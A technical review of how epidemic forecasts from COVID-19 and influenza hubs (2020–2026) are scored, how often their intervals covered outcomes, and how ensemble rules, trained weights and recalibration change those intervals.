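Fixed levels don't address his more general complaint about scoring forecasts one at a time and then adding up the results. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of landing heads. Under the standard scoring rules, the expert gets the same total whether 50 tosses land heads or all 100 do, although 100 heads would be strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong. The significance test based on scores doesn't help either, because each toss has the same penalty whether it lands heads or tails, so the variance in the test's denominator is zero.

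A ranking can still show that the expert's forecast was poor if someone else made a better one. After 100 heads, a rival who gave heads a probability of 99% on each toss would have a total logarithmic score of −1, compared with −69 for the expert. If all the competitors believe the coin is fair, however, they get the same score, and the ranking can't show that they are wrong. The same can happen in a forecast hub when every model makes the same wrong assumption about transmission.

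The WIS does vary with the outcome, so this problem affects epidemic forecasts less than coin tosses, but it still affects them. For forecasts with symmetric quantiles, a model that is 50 admissions too low every week has the same average WIS as one that is 50 too low and 50 too high in alternate weeks. Splitting the score into over- and underprediction distinguishes these two cases, but it can't distinguish misses scattered over a season from the same misses in consecutive weeks. Only a test that uses the order of the misses can detect that difference. Cooke prefers scoring rules for average probabilities, which compare a whole set of forecasts with the observed frequencies. His main concern was that if a score penalizes individual experts' overconfidence too lightly, using it to combine their forecasts could produce poorly calibrated results.

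## How often published intervals contained the outcome, 2020 to 2026

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub has kept a dated public copy of every forecast since April 2020, so nobody can widen an interval after seeing the outcome. Researchers have used this and similar archives to measure coverage over thousands of forecasts, and in one case millions. They usually report coverage alongside relative WIS, the score used to rank the models, and the two measures often lead to different conclusions about which forecasts to trust.

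### Ranking teams that skip weeks

A plain average of the WIS favors teams that stay away when forecasting is hard. Scores rise with the counts, so a team that takes a break during a surge ends up with a low average. Relative WIS instead compares each pair of models on the forecasts that both submitted. For models i and j,

θᵢⱼ = average WIS of i / average WIS of j, over their shared forecasts

A model's overall rating is the geometric mean of its ratios against all M models, including a ratio of 1 against itself. Dividing by the baseline's rating gives the final figure:

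θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M)

relative WIS of i = θᵢ / θ_baseline

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) call this a pairwise comparison tournament in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. The baseline always scores 1, and lower scores are better.

In an invented example, half the weeks are quiet and half are hard to forecast. Model A forecasts every week, while model B forecasts only the quiet ones.

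| Model | Average WIS, quiet weeks | Average WIS, hard weeks | Plain average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1 |
| A | 8 | 60 | 34 | 0.67 |
| B | 9 | – | 9 | 0.83 |

By the plain average, B looks nearly four times as good as A. But A is better in the quiet weeks they share, with a ratio of 8/9 = 0.89. Against the baseline, A's ratio is 34/55 = 0.62 and B's is 9/10 = 0.90. The ratings are therefore

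θ_A = (1 × 0.89 × 0.62)^(1/3) = 0.82

θ_B = (1 × 1.125 × 0.90)^(1/3) = 1.00

θ_baseline = (1 × 1.62 × 1.11)^(1/3) = 1.22

Dividing the unrounded ratings gives 0.67 for A and 0.83 for B. B's result is better than its direct ratio of 0.90 because the baseline is hard to beat in quiet weeks, when the last count is a good guess for the next one. Even A only reached 0.80 in those weeks. The tournament partly adjusts B's result for this, but it can't show how B would have done in the hard weeks.

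Evaluations usually compute coverage over only the forecasts each team submitted, without adjusting for those it skipped, so a team that submits none during a surge can have better coverage than one that does.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models that forecast weekly deaths, including the hub's own ensemble and baseline. The forecasts span 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The table shows results for seven of the models over the 50 states, with horizons of one to four weeks combined.

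| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| Karlen-pypm | 47% | 86% | 0.64 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

Most models were overconfident. The median coverage of 95% intervals across the 28 models was 79%, and only three reached 90%. The ensemble had the best score and came close to nominal coverage at both levels. The baseline's penalties were much larger, but its coverage was almost as good because its intervals were wide enough to reflect its uncertainty.

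The results for USC-SI_kJalpha show how little the WIS penalizes overconfidence. The model's 95% intervals missed nearly half of all outcomes, yet it scored 25% better than the baseline and also beat UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, whose 95% intervals missed only 9%. A health department that chose its model by score alone could have gotten 95% intervals that missed about ten times as often as the stated 5%.

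For most models, coverage rates barely changed between one and four weeks ahead, even though the baseline's average WIS nearly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1. Their intervals must have widened about as fast as their errors grew. A few teams also forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, and coverage at those longer horizons was stable or fell. Most of the extra penalty there came from forecasts that were too low, because the models didn't allow enough for a new wave.

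The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. This shortfall is less certain than it would be with 14,260 independent forecasts, because the 14,260 behind it cover only a handful of waves and their errors are correlated.

### COVID-19 cases in the United States

Case forecasts were much less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts submitted between July 28, 2020, and December 21, 2021. About 97% were for counties, 280,132 were for states and territories, and 5,136 were for the whole country. For cases, the hub asked for only seven quantiles, which give the median and the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals.

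No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23% for some models, and only LNQ-ens1, a machine-learning ensemble, reached 90% at every scale. That model stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Relative WIS adjusts somewhat for the missing months, but the coverage figure does not, so LNQ-ens1 may have done well partly because it missed those waves.

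According to the paper's abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but at the state level only seven of 22 models did. Coverage was worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but one-week coverage also fell in surges. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the state and territory counts even one week ahead. In the last set of case forecasts that CDC posted, in December 2021, the counts for most locations fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

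In Britain, the intervals of case forecasts also contained the outcome too rarely. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that in 2021 a hub ensemble's 50% intervals covered 38% of outcomes and its 90% intervals covered 69%. Forecasts made by human judgment instead of a model had about equally poor coverage.

### Influenza admissions

FluSight switched from forecasting outpatient visits to forecasting hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) covers 23 models in the first season and 18 in the second, again counting the ensemble and baseline. It includes forecasts for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The first season's evaluation spans only 18 weeks, from late February to June 2022, because hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until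 February 2.

| Forecast | 50% intervals, all horizons | 95% intervals, 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 2021–22 | 48% | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| Baseline, 2021–22 | 49% | 82% | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| Ensemble, 2022–23 | 56% | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| Baseline, 2022–23 | 49% | 79% | 74% | 71% | 70% |

The ensemble's relative WIS fell from 0.82 in the first season to 0.77 in the second, so it improved against the baseline even though its 95% coverage got worse. The baseline's coverage fell even further. Mathis and colleagues suggest that a lack of past data may have contributed to the poor calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation, because teams had more data in the second season. The 2022–23 epidemic also started unusually early and rose steeply to a peak of 26,600 weekly admissions in early December.

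The model with the best score in 2022–23 was again not the one with the highest coverage. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the best relative WIS, 0.61, and its 95% intervals contained 78% of outcomes. UMass-trends_ensemble had the highest 95% coverage, 89%, but came sixth with a relative WIS of 0.80. Its intervals had been too wide the season before, when the 95% intervals contained 97% of outcomes and the 50% intervals 71%. That extra width was not enough to keep coverage at 95% in the steeper epidemic of 2022–23.

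### Why deaths were easier than cases

The hub ensembles' coverage depended heavily on what they were forecasting:

| Ensemble forecasts | 50% intervals | 95% intervals | Change from 1 to 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 deaths | 53% | 90% | Small for most models |
| European COVID-19 deaths | Above 50% at short horizons | About 95% | Stable at the 95% level |
| US flu admissions, two seasons | 48% and 56% | 86% and 81% | Down 6 to 8 points |
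| European COVID-19 cases | About 50% at 1 week | About 95% at 1 week | Increasingly overconfident |
| US COVID-19 cases | 36% at most | Below 50% in surges | Worse |

The American studies do not allow a fair comparison of deaths with cases, because they cover different periods. The evaluation of deaths ended in October 2021, while the evaluation of cases included the start of the Omicron wave, when forecasts were at their worst. Sherratt and colleagues provide better evidence because they evaluated forecasts of both outcomes in 32 European countries over the same 52 weeks, from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble's relative WIS for cases rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, so it lost most of its advantage over the baseline. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

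*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found the same difference in autumn 2020. Several models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only at shorter horizons for cases. Intervals tended to be too narrow.

One reason is that people usually die weeks after they test positive, so this week's cases help predict deaths in the coming weeks. Of the 28 models of US deaths, 24 used case data. No equally clear signal precedes cases. Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in France, which also performed well, generally used local case counts too.

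Errors about transmission also compound faster in case forecasts than in death forecasts. The typical time from one COVID-19 infection to the next is less than a week. If it is five days, there are five to six rounds of infection in four weeks, and a 10% error in the number of people each case infects becomes an error of about 70% in the case count. Deaths four weeks from now depend largely on infections that have already happened. The delay from infection to death also varies between people, so a sudden spike in infections leads to a smoother curve of deaths spread over several weeks.

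Sherratt and colleagues add that death reports were more consistent than case reports, which changed with testing. But irregular reporting doesn't seem to explain the American failures. Lopez and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated their analysis of scores without the weeks that states had later revised, and again without outliers. These checks could still miss a gradual shift to home testing.

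The advantage for deaths may come partly from small counts. Many states and countries report few deaths in a week, and intervals for small counts have inflated coverage because counts are whole numbers. This would fit the European finding that the 50% intervals for deaths were too wide at short horizons and improved at longer ones, where the intervals span more values.

Flu admissions rank between COVID-19 deaths and cases in the table. Hospital admission also comes between the two in time, soon after infection. But influenza is a different disease with different surveillance data, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the difference in coverage is due to timing.

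### When the misses happened

In the best weeks of the 2022–23 season, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained every state's count. In late November, as admissions climbed, the one-week-ahead intervals contained only 29% of state counts. The lowest weekly coverage for four-week-ahead intervals was 15%.

Coverage of four-week-ahead forecasts was at least 90% in 19 of the 31 weeks of 2022–23, but in only 7 of the 18 weeks of 2021–22. Average coverage was still lower in 2022–23, at 78% compared with 83%, because its bad weeks were much worse. Coverage in the other 12 weeks of that season averaged at most 59%.

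Clustering could also explain why the ensemble's 50% intervals looked slightly too wide that season, with 56% coverage, while its 95% intervals looked much too narrow, with 81%. For example, if the 50% and 95% intervals contained 70% and 98% of outcomes in seven weeks out of ten, and 20% and 40% in the rest, their average coverage would be 55% and 81%. If normally distributed forecasts had instead been slightly too wide every week, 56% coverage at the 50% level would have meant about 97% at the 95% level.

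Unexpected changes in an epidemic can affect several states at once, so even an ideal forecaster's misses would cluster to some extent. But over enough seasons, that forecaster's 95% intervals would still contain the outcome 95% of the time, and most of the hubs' averages were lower.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether forecast quality depended on the phase of the epidemic. They classified each week in each state by its estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each case was infecting at the time. A week was "increasing" if this number had a 90% probability of being above 1 and "decreasing" if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. They classified the weeks in between as peaks or low points. After adjusting for case counts and forecast horizon, they found that scores were generally worst in increasing weeks, next worst in decreasing weeks, and better at peaks and low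 points.

The labels refer to the week that a model was trying to predict, so this result can be consistent with forecasts failing at turning points. If a model extends a rise past the peak, its worst errors fall in the weeks after the peak, which count as decreasing. For example, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that cases peaked on July 17, 2021, and that all the forecasting approaches severely overpredicted them for the next three weeks. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers January to April 2021, models struggled instead with a rise, the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March, even though stable restrictions had made forecasting easier than before.

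Coverage followed a similar pattern to the scores in the phase analysis. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In these periods, the hub ensemble often predicted a rise or fall, but too slow a one. The baseline always predicts no change, yet it did better than many individual models because its wide intervals contained more of the change that occurred.

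Results for deaths were more mixed. Cramer and colleagues looked at states and periods in which deaths had changed quickly. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals were very wide and contained at least 95% of outcomes, even though the forecasts were too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell. Intervals can therefore maintain good coverage in a fast-moving wave, but they may have to be so wide that the forecast is of little use for planning.

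Cramer and colleagues picked these waves in hindsight, and warn that scoring models only on such periods would favor models that regularly predict dramatic changes, even in the many weeks when none occur. The weekly flu figures avoid this problem because they cover the whole season.

Average coverage was therefore a poor guide to coverage during a surge. The ensemble's average of 90% for US deaths looked good, but its intervals contained far fewer of the outcomes in some waves. For US cases and for flu admissions in 2022–23, the averages alone were low enough to show a problem.

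### The seasons since 2023

The newer hubs benefit from several years of data and a less volatile COVID-19 epidemic. RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, collects forecasts of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 26 countries. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), the ensemble's intervals were broadly reliable in the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25, but they generally tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries. The ensemble's advantage over other forecasts shrank in certain weeks, and the researchers suspect a combination of fewer participating teams, changes in the epidemics, noisier data and late reports.

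England's forecasts for winter 2024–25 had some of the best coverage in this period. The UK Health Security Agency combined its own models to predict daily hospital admissions up to 14 days ahead. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes for all the diseases and geographic levels examined. The 50% intervals often contained more than half. Some of that excess may again arise because admissions are whole numbers, and a single local health area has few in a day.

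Good coverage was easier to achieve that winter partly because COVID-19 admissions were nearly flat. Influenza was harder to forecast, and coverage dropped in mid-November when admissions began to rise earlier than expected. The agency then paused its forecasts over Christmas and New Year, just as the flu wave peaked, so the coverage figures exclude what was probably the most difficult part of the season. When Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for those weeks, the forecasts scored poorly.

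The US CDC received forecasts of flu hospital admissions from 53 models in 2025–26 and ranked the 39 that had submitted at least 75% of the forecasts. The FluSight ensemble came seventh, and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. It had finished second of 23 in 2021–22 and fifth of 18 in 2022–23. Over a longer period, Hines and colleagues found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts every season, while no single type of model was consistently best.

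The ensemble ranked high, but after four seasons of admissions forecasts, its intervals still missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall.

Most models learn from similar surveillance data, so people who also follow the news might notice a change sooner. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested this with 16 markets on the betting site Polymarket for the cumulative rate of US flu hospitalizations between January and May 2026. They converted the market prices and the FluSight forecasts into probabilities for the same ranges of values.

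The market ranked at about the 17th percentile of FluSight models, and the FluSight ensemble beat it on every score. The best mixture of the market and ensemble forecasts gave the market no weight under the logarithmic score or the Brier score, which measures squared errors in probabilities. Under the CRPS, the market's weight was 18%, but the gain was negligible. The market did this poorly despite an advantage, since its average score included prices from after the FluSight deadline. In the first market, traders put nearly 8% of the probability on totals below the number already reported, even though a cumulative count can't fall. Trading was thin, at $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week. The markets opened only in January, so it is unknown whether traders would have predicted the late-December surge.

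## How combining forecasts changes their intervals, 2020 to 2026

A hub ensemble merges other teams' forecasts by a fixed rule, without modelling the epidemic itself. The choice of rule can nearly double the width of the published interval.

Three rules matter here. Quantile averaging takes each level τ in turn and averages what the M models submitted for it, using weights that sum to 1:

q(τ) = w₁q₁(τ) + … + w_M q_M(τ)

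A median ensemble takes the median of the same M numbers instead. The linear pool averages probabilities. For every possible count x,

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + w_M F_M(x)

which amounts to picking a model at random and drawing the outcome from its forecast.

The submission format makes some ways of combining forecasts easier than others. When FluSight teams submitted probabilities for bins, averaging those probabilities across models gave a linear pool. With quantiles, taking an average or median needs one line of code, but a linear pool requires each model's whole distribution. The software that Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* therefore fits a smooth curve through each model's quantiles, assumes a shape for the tails, and pools samples from the resulting distributions.

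### Two forecasts that disagree

Suppose two models, A and B, forecast weekly admissions with normal distributions. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 10, but A's is centered on 80 and B's on 120.

| | 50% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 73 to 87 | 60 to 100 |
| Forecast B | 113 to 127 | 100 to 140 |
| Quantile average | 93 to 107 | 80 to 120 |
| Linear pool | 80 to 120 | 64 to 136 |

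Both combinations have a mean of 100. The quantile average keeps the standard deviation of 10. The pool's variance is the average variance of the two forecasts plus the variance of their centers, 100 + 400 = 500, so its standard deviation is about 22. The pool has peaks near 80 and 120, and it makes a count near 100 about a quarter as likely as a count near either peak. With two forecasts, the median ensemble is the same as the quantile average.

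Which combination has better coverage depends on why A and B disagree:

| How outcomes behave | Quantile average, 50% and 95% intervals | Linear pool, 50% and 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| They scatter around 100 with standard deviation 10 | 50% and 95% | 95% and over 99.9% |
| They follow A half the time and B half the time | 9% and 48% | 50% and 95% |

In the first row, A and B have opposite errors of 20, which cancel when averaged. In the second, their forecasts differ because they assume different outcomes of an uncertain event, such as whether a new variant will take over. Averaging their quantiles then produces a narrow interval around a middle value to which neither model assigns much probability.

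Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing the rule on these grounds in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. They simulated outbreaks in which four models disagreed about the transmission rate and about whether immunity wanes. Waning affected total cases over a year because it determined whether the disease caused one wave or kept circulating. For that total, the pool had the better CRPS for 84% of simulated outcomes. Waning hardly affected the size of the peak, and quantile averaging scored better for 71% of the peaks when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates.

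### Pooling calibrated forecasts

Neither A nor B was calibrated in that example, since each model's 95% interval contained only about half of the outcomes. If the models are calibrated and differ from one another, the pool is always too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) give a short proof in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. The pool's PIT is the weighted average of the models' PITs:

u = w₁u₁ + … + w_M u_M

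A calibrated model's PIT is uniform, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's PIT is an average of its models' PITs, so its variance is smaller unless those PITs are perfectly correlated, and its values gather in the middle of the histogram.

Suppose admissions equal 100 plus three independent random terms, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. One team knows the first term in advance and another knows the second. Each team centers its forecast correctly given what it knows and reports a variance of 200 for the two terms it doesn't know, so both teams are calibrated. But the 50% intervals of their linear pool contain 62% of outcomes, and its 95% intervals contain 98.5%. Quantile averaging also produces intervals that are too wide, containing 56% and 97.6% of outcomes.

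The disagreement between the teams raises the pool's variance to 250, which is 50 more than the teams' average variance. It also makes the pool's center more accurate than either team's, because the center draws on both surprises, and this reduces the mean squared error from 200 to 150. The pool's variance therefore exceeds its mean squared error by 100, twice the disagreement. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that the same relationships hold for the CRPS. For every outcome, the pool's score is the models' average score minus their disagreement. Krüger also shows that averaging the quantiles of calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast, though one with less stated uncertainty than the pool.

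Correcting each model's forecasts before combining them therefore can't be enough. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, combining 27 FluSight models and then correcting the combined forecast gave better logarithmic scores than correcting the models first.

Most hub models are overconfident, however, so the pool's extra width can help. Shandross and colleagues rebuilt equally weighted ensembles from the FluSight submissions of 2021–22 and 2022–23. The results below exclude national forecasts and combine horizons of one to four weeks.

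| Rule | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median ensemble | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile average | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 50% | 78% |

The pool's median forecasts were no more accurate than the median ensemble's, with average errors of 52.4 and 52.1 admissions, so its better score must come from the rest of the distribution. A pool's intervals widen when the models disagree, which helped in the steep epidemic of 2022–23. The two quantile rules performed better in the milder season before it. Two seasons are too few to show which kind of season is typical, but the difference between 96% and 81% coverage is large for anyone who plans around the 95% interval.

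### From the mean to the median

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub started by averaging quantiles and switched to medians in July 2020. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain that teams occasionally submitted wild forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or faulty input data. Suppose a third model joins A and B with a forecast centered on 400. The center of the quantile average moves to 200, with a 95% interval of 180 to 220, a range to which all three models gave little probability. The center of the median ensemble moves only to 120.

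In February 2021, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths at once. The data were corrected within a week by spreading those deaths over earlier dates, but forecasts had already been submitted, and some differed by orders of magnitude. An equally weighted average of the quantiles performed very badly that week. In most weeks, the mean and median ensembles scored about the same, so the median was useful mainly for limiting the effect of occasional extreme forecasts.

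Outliers are also the main practical objection to the linear pool. In a pool of 30 equally weighted models, each model contributes 3.3% of the probability. Only 2.5% should lie above the upper end of a 95% interval, so one absurdly high forecast can set that end for the whole ensemble. A hub could remove outliers before pooling, but Ray and colleagues warn that a forecast of exponential growth can look absurd and still be right.

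The median has the same weakness, because it ignores a lone model's forecast, however well founded. In July 2021, only one model in the US hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. The median ensemble's intervals also tend to be about as wide as those of a typical member, even when the members' forecasts are far apart. Howerton and colleagues note that taking the median of probabilities instead of quantiles usually gives the same forecast, so switching doesn't help.

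The hub's 95% intervals for US deaths reached 90% coverage, compared with 79% for the typical model, probably because errors in the models' centers partly canceled when the forecasts were combined. If errors are roughly normal and the interval width stays the same, making the errors about a quarter smaller is enough to raise coverage from 79% to 90%.

### Weights learned from past scores

A hub can also give more influence to models that have done well, which forecasters call training the ensemble. Ray and colleagues based each model's weight on its recent relative WIS, r:

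wₘ = exp(−θrₘ) / Σ exp(−θrⱼ)

If θ is 0, all models get equal weight. If θ is 5, three models with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week, the researchers used only the data available at the time to choose the θ that would have given an ensemble of the ten best models from the previous 12 weeks the best WIS over that period.

In April 2021, the hub's researchers reported in the International Institute of Forecasters' *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* that trained ensembles might be more accurate on average than untrained ones. They then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. For deaths, the weighted median beat the unweighted median in nearly every week, and the hub adopted it in November 2021. For cases, the weighted median did much worse than the unweighted one,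 with an average WIS about 2,400 higher per state forecast.

The difference arose because the best models performed more consistently for deaths than for cases. Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes consistently forecast deaths well, so past scores were useful for setting weights. For cases, the trained ensemble relied heavily on LNQ-ens1 until that model stopped submitting in June 2021. Karlen-pypm then earned a high weight by forecasting the rise of the Delta wave well, but it kept predicting growth as the wave peaked, and within weeks it had the worst score in the hub. Another model followed the same pattern in the Omicron wave. Weights based on the past few weeks' scores favor models suited to the recent phase of the epidemic, which may be over by the time the weights adjust.

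Capping any one model's weight at 20% or 30% would have avoided much of the damage, and the hub introduced a 30% cap in January 2022. In Europe, trained ensembles did worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left some countries with very few forecasts to combine.

### Trained ensembles for flu admissions

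Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, applied the same weight formula to three FluSight seasons, 2022–23 to 2024–25. They built weighted medians and weighted means, trained on the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks, and capped each weight at 30%. They included only models that had forecast in every week of the training window. They compared these ensembles with the unweighted median that CDC had used, over 14, 23 and 21 weeks of the three seasons, respectively.

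Each cell below gives the relative WIS for states and territories, then the coverage of the 95% intervals. In this study the unweighted median, not the baseline, has a relative WIS of 1.

| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted median | 1.00, 81% | 1.00, 92% | 1.00, 91% |
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 0.87, 87% | 0.97, 94% | 0.96, 94% |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.90, 87% | 1.03, 94% | 1.01, 93% |
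| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.92, 88% | 0.97, 95% | 1.01, 94% |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 0.89, 82% | 0.98, 95% | 0.96, 94% |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 0.95, 84% | 0.98, 95% | 1.01, 95% |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 0.91, 85% | 0.94, 96% | 1.04, 95% |

All 18 weighted results had coverage closer to 95% than the unweighted median did in the same season, but only 13 had a better WIS.

National forecasts performed less consistently. In 2022–23, the three weighted means had 2.3 to 3.6 times the WIS of the unweighted median, worse than the baseline at 1.43 times. Two years later, the two-week weighted mean was the best national ensemble, with a relative WIS of 0.80 and 96% coverage, although its 50% intervals contained 76% of outcomes.

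Some of the improvement in 2022–23 may have come from leaving out models with gaps in their record, rather than from the weights. Because of the attendance rule, the weighted state ensembles contained only four to nine models in any week. With four models and a cap of 30%, every weight must be between 10% and 30%, which is not far from equal.

Weights from one season are also hard to carry into the next. Teams join, leave and rebuild their models, and the number of models available to Frutos and colleagues rose from 26 to 30 to 37, so they started again each autumn. Starting again uses up at least the first few weeks of the season, and in 2022–23 the epidemic came so early that they couldn't compare all the ensembles before the peak. Longer records make training easier. Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for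 Seasonal Influenza*, had forecasts from the same 27 models going back to 2010/11. But even a stable set of models gives only one new epidemic a year to learn from, and different models may do better in the next one.

Equal weights also have theoretical support. Krüger shows that they are optimal for a linear pool, under the CRPS and related scores, if all models have the same expected score and every pair of models differs by the same amount on average. Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. But when the differences in skill are small or short-lived, errors in estimating the weights can easily worsen the forecast more than the right weights would improve it.

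Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the better choice for flu until a trained ensemble consistently beats it. Their results support this conclusion for national forecasts, where the weighted medians averaged a relative WIS of 1.00 over the three seasons and three training windows. For states, the average was 0.96 and the worst single result was 1.03, so a capped weighted median would have risked little and usually brought coverage closer to 95%. The version with a two-week training window beat the unweighted median for states in all three seasons, though nobody had picked it in advance. Weighted means are harder to recommend because they failed on national forecasts in 2022–23. The case for training was much stronger for COVID-19 deaths, where the same few models stayed ahead for months.

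## Correcting miscalibrated intervals from past errors, 2021 to 2026

Giving more weight to models with good scores brings coverage closer to 95% only as a by-product. A forecaster can also use past errors to correct the intervals directly. If outcomes have exceeded a model's 0.9 quantile 20% of the time instead of 10%, the next 0.9 quantile should be higher. Making this correction doesn't require knowing what caused the error or how the model works, so a hub could apply it to any team's submissions or to its own ensemble.

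### Relabeling quantiles with past PIT values

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, by Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, starts from the PIT, the level at which each outcome fell in its own forecast. Let G(p) be the share of a model's past PIT values at or below p, and let g be the matching density. A calibrated model has G(p) = p. For any other model, the corrected distribution function and density are

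F*(y) = G(F(y))

f*(y) = g(F(y)) × f(y)

Suppose 10% of past outcomes fell at or below a model's 0.025 quantile and 90% fell at or below its 0.975 quantile. Its 95% intervals then contained only 80% of outcomes. If this model had issued the invented forecast, the correction would relabel the interval from 60 to 170 as the 80% interval without changing its endpoints.

The new 95% interval has to use quantiles further out in the tails of the original forecast. With normally distributed errors, its upper end would be the model's original 0.9986 quantile, but hub submissions stop at 0.99. Rumack and colleagues avoided this problem because they worked with FluSight's old bins, which cover the whole range of outcomes.

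If future PIT values have the same distribution as past ones, the correction raises the expected logarithmic score by

∫₀¹ g(p) ln g(p) dp

This is zero for a flat PIT histogram and positive for any other. But the assumption often fails in epidemics, because many models predict too little change. Their PIT values are too high before the peak and too low after it. In the earlier example, the model's PIT density is 2p while admissions rise and 2(1 − p) while they fall. The pooled histogram is flat, so a correction based on it changes nothing. Correcting each phase separately gains ln 2 − ½ = 0.19, which raises the typical probability of the outcome by 21%.

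Forecasters can't be sure in real time whether the peak has passed, so Rumack and colleagues selected past forecasts by calendar week. For example, they corrected a week 6 forecast with PIT values from weeks 3 to 9 of other seasons, pooled over ten regions and the nation. To estimate G, they combined a smoothed version of the observed distribution, a fitted beta distribution and no correction, choosing the weights that gave the best logarithmic score on the training seasons.

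The correction was tested on 27 flu models over nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19. It improved the average logarithmic score of almost every model for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. PIT histograms became nearly flat for all but two models, both of which scored worse than a forecast giving every bin equal probability. The average gain was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by one week. For the FluSight ensemble, the gain was equivalent to shortening the horizon by only about two days.

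The correction was less reliable for the start, peak week and peak height of the season, where it helped about three quarters of the models. These outcomes are known by spring, and a forecast that puts all its probability on the correct outcome has a PIT value near 0.5. Many such values make the model look underconfident, so a correction trained on them wrongly narrows forecasts made before the peak.

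The researchers corrected each season's forecasts using the other eight seasons, so the test relied on hindsight. For 2010–11, all eight came later. This may not matter much, since the beta version improved average scores with only two training seasons (about 150 PIT values) and the smoothed version with four. A bigger difference from practice is that each model used the same method in all nine seasons, whereas real teams keep changing theirs.

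Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (July 2026) relabel intervals by their past interval scores in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*. For each level a model can state, they plot the average distance by which outcomes fell outside its intervals against the intervals' average width. The interval score is the width plus 2/α times that distance, so points with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope −α/2. The best interval for a given α is at the point where the lowest such line touches the curve. For the overconfident model above, with normal errors, the line for α = 0.05 touches the curve at the interval the model called 99.7%, so the forecaster should publish that interval as the 95% interval.

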